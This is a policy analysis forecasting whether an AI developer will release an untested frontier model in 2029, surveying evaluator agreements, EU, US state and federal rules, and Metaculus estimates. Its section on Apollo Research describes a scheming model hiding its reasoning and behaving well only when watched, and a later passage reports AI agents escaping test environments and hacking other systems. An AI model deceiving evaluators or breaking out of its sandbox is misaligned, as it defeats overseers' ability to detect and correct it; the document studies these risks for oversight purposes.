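The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the White House published some on December 3 that it had agreed with the six signatories. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing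 their work.

The 2026 accord is weaker on testing before release than an older promise. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the White House that they would put their AI systems through internal and external security testing before release. The accord's third layer is about a company's controls rather than its systems.

### How embedding works

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

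METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power, because it can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change.

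Anthropic also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and says it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

OpenAI's four agreements of November 16 cover different subjects. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour. It will also examine whether models have tried this during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from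 rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits. A further METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring.

The other two assessors are Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, and its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

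### Why Apollo wants to see the training run

Evaluators favor embedding partly because a test just before launch may come too late to capture the most important evidence. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about one danger, scheming.

According to Apollo, a scheming model can get past tests of its final checkpoint only if two things are true. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything flagrant while people are watching, and its reasoning must be so hard to interpret that nobody can work out what it would do in other circumstances.

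But a model might meet both conditions at the end of training without having met them throughout. Halfway through, it might reason openly about pleasing its graders to protect some other goal. Further training could then hide this reasoning without changing the goal. An evaluator with access to the intermediate checkpoint could read the reasoning, which would not show up in the final checkpoint.

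Apollo proposes letting evaluators test intermediate checkpoints, examine the data and rewards that shaped the model, or review a log of the developer's decisions during training. The log could show how many times the developer noticed alarming reasoning in the model and responded by training it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing that once may be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks good to the developer. Evaluators who see only the finished model can't tell how many rounds there were.

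These inspections can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a launch. Protecting developers' secrets is harder. Training data is valuable only in bulk, so developers can protect it by keeping the analysis on their own machines. But an evaluator can remember an algorithmic trick that fits into two sentences, so developers usually rely on a non-disclosure agreement to protect it.

The argument is plausible but speculative. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to see during training, and that nobody has yet seen such schemers emerge in the wild. It also intends to do these assessments itself. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which strengthens Apollo's case somewhat and is why Apollo Research (2026) has called for deeper access in general.

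The argument matters less for biological and cyberattack risks. For these, the public needs to know what the released model can do, and a late checkpoint without safeguards is the right thing to test. Training-run assessments should therefore supplement capability tests before release. A developer that offered them instead would leave the public without the information it needs about these risks.

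### What an auditor can leave untested

None of the autumn agreements described above requires a developer to have every new model tested for dangerous capabilities. METR's company-wide work isn't designed to do that either. METR describes the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as "entity-based rather than model-specific", to be repeated at intervals rather than for each new release.

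OpenAI could keep to all of its published November plans and still launch its next flagship with no outside test for two dangers, biological weapons and the ability to break into networks. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed its four agreements, and the outside tests of that model came under separate arrangements. If OpenAI again waits 75 days between flagships, the next one will arrive around January 31, 2027, while Apollo's team is still working on its four questions about subversion. Neither those questions nor METR's assignments cover either danger.

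Embedding outside evaluators in a company may make capability tests more likely at companies that do it. An embedded team already has laptops, contracts and security clearance, so it can start testing a new checkpoint quickly, and it will probably hear about a launch well before an outsider would. A forecaster therefore has some reason to lower the odds of an untested flagship from Anthropic or OpenAI, but little reason to do so for their cheaper models.

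The accord's auditor is further removed from any particular model. Suppose Meta hires an accounting firm in December, and the firm confirms that Meta runs its own biology tests on schedule and that managers read the results. Meta would have kept its promise, but a model it released the following spring with no other outside work would still count as released without third-party evaluation under both the strict and the lenient reading.

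### Who may audit, and what they may publish

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. One might even hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules about accreditation, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

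Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from helping to evaluate it, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Whether Accenture would satisfy the evaluators' letter depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but an assessor that could one day sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

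Rules like these help evaluators who want to be independent, but they don't stop a developer from choosing a more compliant evaluator.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the current talk of auditing and verification is premature because AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outsiders to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers could then form their own views and more easily tell tough evaluators from friendly ones. Companies would also learn from each other's safety work, which they now find legally and socially awkward to share in private.

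METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how far practice is from this ideal, and why. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own internal report. METR had much deeper access for its November study of AI research, which Anthropic redacted heavily.

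So a company's formal power to block a report is a poor guide to how much the public will learn. Evaluators with deep access see more confidential information, and more of what they see is redacted. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a study of how fast AI is speeding up research, because the best evidence may be methods that a rival would want to copy.

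The redaction terms of the November study were also much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR may have begun the study under older terms, but if it didn't, the October categories are less narrow than they sound.

METR could at least disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it published a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers will therefore usually know that something is missing,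 which is an improvement on a system card that omits it without saying so.

### Enforcement

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

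Critics have recent evidence for doubting self-policing. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported on company emails from before the Hugging Face incident. According to Duball's account of the story, OpenAI staff raised security concerns that went unheeded, and executives pushed for faster model testing, which then lacked appropriate security checks. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

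Zuckerberg answered that the accord is a start and not the only thing the companies will ever do. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text acknowledges that the measures may eventually belong in law. The December deadlines modestly support his view, since officials came back after two months and got dates. Journalists could easily spot a missed date, but the company would face only embarrassment unless a law or contract made the promise enforceable.

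### Promises kept and weakened

The 2023 promise has the longest record, and companies kept it unevenly. OpenAI kept it for o3 in April 2025. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which is better access than many testers get. Google and Meta had also signed, but they released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 with no known outside test beforehand. Both named testers again in early 2026, so the lapse seems to have been temporary. Neither company faced obvious consequences for it.

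Anthropic has kept its September pledge fairly well. METR's researchers were inside the company about a month later, and in November METR published its view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, a finding a company would not choose to publicize. The heavy redactions count against Anthropic, though METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic also made the pledge after refusing to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and its arrangement with METR would not prevent another refusal.

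OpenAI has weakened its pledge, at least for now. Altman had promised assessors employee-level access, but in November the company offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each assessment. It presented its agreements with assessors as fulfilling the White House Accord, whose broad terms are easier to meet, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads this as an apparent retreat. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, so it could still deliver what Altman described.

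Six announcements will probably be made by the December 31 deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI can name evaluators they already have. Whom Google, Meta and xAI hire, and for what, matters more. Hiring a firm with experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities would be a good sign for 2029, while hiring one that only checks paperwork would change the forecast very little.

The length of time involved is another reason to discount all of these promises. About 20 months passed between the 2023 promise and the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The September 2026 pledges would have to last 39 months to cover all of 2029, through changes of leadership, strategy and perhaps ownership at several of the companies that made them.

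## What the law requires before release

No law now in force in the United States or the European Union flatly forbids releasing a frontier model that no outsider has tested. The EU comes closest, because companies that signed its code of practice must use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. California requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028, but of the company rather than its models. The federal government has only a voluntary testing scheme, though in June 2026 it took one developer's models off the market and delayed another's.

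| Rules | Whom they cover | What they require | Before release? | Exceptions | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies offering models with "systemic risk" in the EU | Evaluation, which the company can do itself | Article 55 sets no date | Research before release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter | An outside test for each systemic risk | Yes | The model is no riskier than an assessed one, or the company can't find an evaluator | Harder to prove compliance with the Act |
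| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with over $500 million in revenue | Disclosure of outside testers' involvement | Yes, or on the same day | Redactions for trade secrets and security | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | The same disclosure | Yes, or on the same day | As in California, plus academic research and a state computing consortium | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
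| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | As in California | The same disclosure, and a yearly audit of the company from 2028 | Disclosure yes, audit no | As in California; companies can follow an equivalent federal law instead | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Nothing; they can offer the government early access | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Anyone can decline | None in the order |

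### The EU's duty to use outsiders

The AI Act alone doesn't require developers to use an outside evaluator. Its Article 55 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) has applied since August 2, 2025, and requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. Roughly, a model has systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. When the Act passed in 2024, it presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations was that capable.

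The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators will assume they comply with the Act. This reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the presumption a strong incentive.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before launch. The requirement applies separately to each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. This is much stricter than the Metaculus question, where one outside test in one dangerous field should be enough. A signatory could breach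 the Code by having only its own staff test for biological risks and still release a model that counts as tested for the question.

Under the Code's definition, independent evaluators can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and they must reach their conclusions free of its control. A firm that earned most of its income from the developer would presumably not qualify. But the definition doesn't mention publication, so a developer could probably keep its right to approve what evaluators publish.

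A signatory can skip the outside test if the new model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher on light-weight benchmarks and have no known difference in design or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The signatory can disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.

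This seems to stop a company from making a large change through a series of small, untested updates. The model used for comparison must have gone through the full assessment, and an update that skipped part of it probably doesn't qualify. Each update would then have to match the last fully assessed model, and small gains would soon add up to too large a difference. Companies can also use models released before the Code came out in July 2025 for comparison, whether or not outsiders tested them, but those models are now too weak to justify exempting a new flagship.

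OpenAI's Pro versions are a harder case. If a Pro version scores higher than the ordinary one on a biology benchmark, Pro is hard to call similarly safe with respect to biological weapons. OpenAI could reply that testing the ordinary version with as much computation as Pro uses also covers Pro, because the Code already requires evaluators to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by varying how much computation it uses.

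The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. A company that searches too late can't use this exception, which makes the Code stricter than OpenAI's own standard of "when available and feasible". Still, evaluators are scarce enough that a company could search in good faith and find none, especially for a new kind of danger.

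Outsiders may never learn that a company used the "similarly safe" exception, because the company doesn't have to publish even a summary of its risk report for such a model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would know more than any forecaster.

### Who signed, and what enforcement looks like

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Companies that haven't signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but they can argue that in-house tests are enough.

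Signing doesn't guarantee an outside test before release, since Mistral signed and the AI Safety Index found no such test for its model. This doesn't prove a breach, because Mistral may have used an exception or the model may not qualify as a systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers only since August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. However, the fine is for breaching the Act, and a signatory that skipped an outside test would lose the presumption but could still try to show that it had complied in some other way. Until the Commission decides such a case, nobody knows what penalty, if any, a missing outside test would bring.

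The first cases may not settle what the law requires before release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. That exemption wouldn't help a company that had already put a model on the market.

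### California and New York: disclosure

California's SB 53 is a pared-back successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they make a new frontier model available to others. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also summarise their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

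California's law doesn't require developers to involve third-party evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the disclosure duty as covering third-party evaluators "if any", so a company that truthfully reports that it used none has complied.

The disclosure should still help forecasters, because a system card that doesn't mention an external test becomes better evidence that none took place. In the earlier example, that omission meant a 71% chance of no test. If the law raises the developer's reporting rate from 90% to 98%, the chance becomes 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02), or about 93%. But a vague reference to "external testers" might satisfy the law, and it would give forecasters much less information.

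The law also makes it riskier to release a model first and document it later. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both had model cards published after release, which would now be a violation for either model if it was over the computing threshold. An "experimental" label probably wouldn't help, since the law exempts only access primarily for developing or evaluating the model, and Google's paying subscribers were using Gemini 2.5 Pro as a product. A developer also couldn't avoid a report by saying a model isn't frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the legal definition depends on computation.

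The requirement is less clear for variants of an existing model. A variant needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model, and each large developer's safety framework describes how it decides whether a change qualifies. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card in March 2026. OpenAI could argue that using more computation per answer doesn't modify a model at all.

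SB 53 may matter more for its effect on the promises in safety frameworks. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches outside assessment. A company that promised an outside test of every new model and then skipped one could therefore be fined. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer phrases like "as appropriate", which are almost impossible to breach. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

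The penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is half the cost of one day's delay in the invented launch example. Only the attorney general can sue. A public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine, particularly if the company sells to banks or governments.

New York's law is nearly the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts Empire AI, the state's computing consortium, and accredited New York universities doing academic research. Commercial developers are not exempt, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million.

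Both states could tighten their rules before 2029. New York's financial regulator, which will oversee the law, may consider further reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. A new definition could cover models trained with less computation. Further disclosure rules still wouldn't require developers to test their models.

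### Illinois: an audit of the company

Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

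Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These independence terms are clearer than those in the White House Accord. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

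An auditor could do all this without running a model. The audit is annual, so it may come months after a release. But the auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, and can check whether its statements about outside evaluators are true. Outsiders have had no way to do that for xAI's unnamed testers of Grok 4. In 2029, a company that falsely claimed to have arranged an outside test would seriously risk being caught, though perhaps too late for the Metaculus resolution date.

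Other legislatures considered audits and dropped them. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Those audits would have checked only whether companies followed their own safety protocols, and the final law doesn't require them. New York's bill also originally included third-party auditors, but MultiState reports that legislators removed them before passage.

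California has since passed SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. The state will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The law might ease the shortage of evaluators and help a forecaster decide which ones to trust.

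### A voluntary federal scheme with unpublished rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under the order, several agencies must build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

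A full 30 days would be about as long as the 20-business-day yardstick for outside tests, but 30 days is the maximum. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The scheme covers only cyberattack, so a model could go through it with no outside test of its abilities in biology or in automating AI research. Under the lenient reading, a cyber test that the agency confirmed would still be enough for the Metaculus question.

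The order set an August 1 deadline for the framework. That date passed without public confirmation that the framework existed, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose pre-release access to American models, and other evaluators would have to take over its work.

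Critics also object to how the order divides the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, as assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI take the lead. CAISI already evaluates models, but its parent agency has only a supporting role under the order. CAISI has published detailed findings on several models, so a forecaster would probably learn more from its tests than from the NSA's.

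### The restrictions of June 2026

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request delayed that launch by at least 12 days.

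The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer now knows what can happen to a company that resists. Lee (2026) drew the same conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center, a progressive think tank and firm critic of the president, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that the government acted in secret, without clear authority from Congress.

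*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* gives two reasons a developer might join the voluntary scheme. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. Taking part may also get its customers early access as trusted partners. But the article also acknowledges that the scheme could become irrelevant if nothing forces developers to join.

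The economic pressure is greater than under the state laws. If each lost day cost $2 million, a figure invented for illustration, Fable 5's 19 days offline would cost $38 million and GPT-5.6's 12-day delay would cost $24 million. The maximum fine for a violation in California is $1 million. An American company with a model that is very good at hacking would be unwise to launch it without telling the government first.

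Government approval isn't the same as a third-party evaluation. OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities for officials, which could mean a test or a briefing. The difference didn't matter in that case, because METR had also tested the model. But if a future developer's only outside contact before launch is a briefing for officials, the release should count as unevaluated by a third party, even if officials approved it.

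The restrictions also depended little on whether anyone had tested the models. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 despite extensive outside testing. A developer could conclude that tests won't protect it from restrictions, or that it needs better tests. The government has done little to help companies decide. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules for when to use it (cited in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

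The Commerce Department has much less power over Chinese developers and downloaded weights. How it uses its power also depends on the president. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, and his successor could revoke the order in a day or use export controls more often.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how close they come to requiring an outside test before release.

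| Proposal | Most relevant provision | Would it rule out an untested release? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Probably not |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Probably, if the regulator runs or commissions tests |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Only if they test each new model |

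The MONITOR Act would change the forecast most. Even under it, a regulator could approve a model based on the developer's own results, much as the FDA relies on drug companies' trials. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have enough access to test every release, but they might spend their time on the company's controls instead, like METR's staff at Anthropic.

All three bills would have to be reintroduced if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passes, so Congress would have to pass it by about July 1, 2027 for them to apply throughout 2029.

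### Releases that remain lawful without an outside test

The laws that take effect in Illinois and New York in January won't make any of the following releases unlawful. Under the rules in force in December 2026, a developer could release each of these models with no outside test, as long as its own safety framework doesn't promise one:

- An American flagship that the company doesn't offer in the EU. California would require only a truthful report, though the federal government might intervene if the model was a strong hacker.
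- A flagship from Meta, or from another company that hasn't signed the EU Code, if the company's own evaluations satisfy Article 55.
- A cheaper model or small update from a company that has signed, if it is no riskier than a fully assessed model. GPT-6.2 Sol might qualify by comparison with Astra.
- A new flagship from a company that has signed, if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator.
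- An open-weight model from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, again if in-house evaluations satisfy Article 55 where it applies. China's own review mostly covers other risks, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to mention outside evaluators in California.

If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google launched a clearly stronger flagship model in Europe without looking for an outside evaluator, it would break the Code and would have to persuade the Commission that its own tests were enough.

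## Estimating the chance of an untested release in 2029

Forecasters on Metaculus have grown more confident that some developer will release an untested frontier model in 2029. The community's estimate on sandman's question was 51% in mid-2025, 60% in October 2025 (49 forecasters), and 75% by June 2026 (63 forecasters). The first and last figures come from the pages of two related Metaculus questions, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) and *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*, which showed the estimate at the time.

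These figures come without reasons, so the rise could reflect news about Chinese models or just the opinions of 14 newcomers. The latest figure is about six months old and predates GLM-5.3, the Illinois audit law, the White House Accord and the evaluators who moved into Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn.

### The index that uses the question

The question is one of eight in Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, which combines forecasts into one number between −100 and 100. Metaculus gives each question a weight, for how informative it is, and a direction, for whether a Yes is good or bad news. The index is the weighted average of the questions. If *pᵢ* is the forecast for question *i*, *wᵢ* its weight and *dᵢ* its direction (+1 or −1), a formula that fits this description is:

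index = 100 × Σ *wᵢdᵢ*(2*pᵢ* − 1) / Σ *wᵢ*

An untested release is presumably bad news, so the question's direction is −1. Before weighting, it would contribute −2 to the index at a probability of 51% and −50 at 75%. With eight equally weighted questions, a rise from 51% to 75% would lower the index by six points.

The real weights probably differ. Each participant at the workshop that produced the index had ten points to distribute, and two topics tied for first in the preliminary results. One was legislation on compliance with safety frameworks, third-party auditing and transparency, and the other was a public list of AI safety incidents. Metaculus said it hoped people would disagree with the weights.

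The index adds no evidence about how likely an untested release is, since it only repackages the forecasts.

### Related questions and their outcomes

| Metaculus question | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will a leading AI lab have no internal safety team in 2026? | 63% (January 2025) | Yes |
| Will three or more labs jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026? | 10% (mid-2025) | No |
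| Will Google DeepMind have its models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026? | 13% (September 2025) | 20% (November 2025) |
| Will the US mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029? | 35% (August 2025) | 34% (June 2026) |
| Will the US government have a formal veto on frontier AI deployment before 2028? | 10% (June 2025) | 10% (October 2025) |
| Will the US government keep a public list of AI safety incidents on January 1, 2030? | 50% (October 2025) | 33% (June 2026) |

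The most similar question with a known outcome is Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* (2024). As with an untested release, one laggard is enough for a Yes, however careful the other labs are. Forecasters leaned towards Yes for 2026 and were right. They were also right to doubt, in Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026*, that rivals would act together. Two correct forecasts are little evidence of a crowd's accuracy, but both fit the view that the least careful developer matters more than the typical one.

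In November 2025, Metaculus put the chance of third-party evaluation at 20% for Google DeepMind, 5% for Amazon and 4% for Microsoft. Google had already reported outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the question's criteria are presumably narrower than its title. A forecast based on the title alone would probably have been close to 100% for Google.

The odds of mandatory federal checks fell from 35% in August 2025, the level in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), to 25% that autumn, and then recovered. In July, 820 forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, put the chance of such a law or order in 2026 at 21%. Manifold's play-money market of the same name reproduces the Metaculus criteria. Any new requirement, such as incident reporting, would count if it aimed to prevent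 material harm and applied to models because of their general capability. The federal government could therefore introduce a qualifying requirement and still leave outside testing optional.

The estimate in Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) stayed at 10% as the number of forecasters rose from 18 to 128. All those forecasts came before June 2026, when the government had Claude Fable 5 suspended and GPT-5.6 held back. The estimate should probably be higher now, but a veto would make an untested release less likely only if officials used it to require tests.

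### How far to trust the crowd

Forecasts from small crowds can shift a lot on little news. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the estimate in Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) fell by 17 points while the number of forecasters rose only from 42 to 53. Very thin markets can even produce inconsistent probabilities. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 69% chance of a national AI safety law before 2029 but only 66% before 2030, even though any law that meets the first deadline also meets the second.

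Metaculus's community prediction is good, but the site's professional forecasters are more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 AI systems were approaching the accuracy of the community prediction but were still far behind the professionals.

People who follow AI closely seem to predict technical progress better than company behaviour. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about 2025. The median forecast was close to the result on four of five benchmarks. But respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

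Epoch AI thinks respondents were wrong mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology and, to a lesser extent, because they overrated companies' reluctance to report dangerous capabilities. Someone who similarly overrated that reluctance when forecasting 2029 would put the chance of an untested release too high.

Unclear criteria are a bigger problem than the size of the crowd. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts* looked for ways to forecast whether companies would break their safety promises, but found many of the promises too vague to judge. For a related question about US law, it defined an independent tester as one with no shares or investment in the developer, and whose key people hadn't been friends with the developer's key employees for more than a year. In a field this small, a friendship rule could disqualify many of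 the best evaluators, so if sandman's criteria had one, a Yes would be close to certain.

However, Metaculus forecasters can read the criteria before they answer, so their 75% is some evidence about what the criteria say as well as what developers will do. This is the best reason to give the forecast weight despite the small number of forecasters.

### From releases to developers

The simplest model treats every release as a separate gamble. If each of *N* frontier releases has a chance *q* of going untested, all of them are tested with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of at least one untested release is therefore:

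P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

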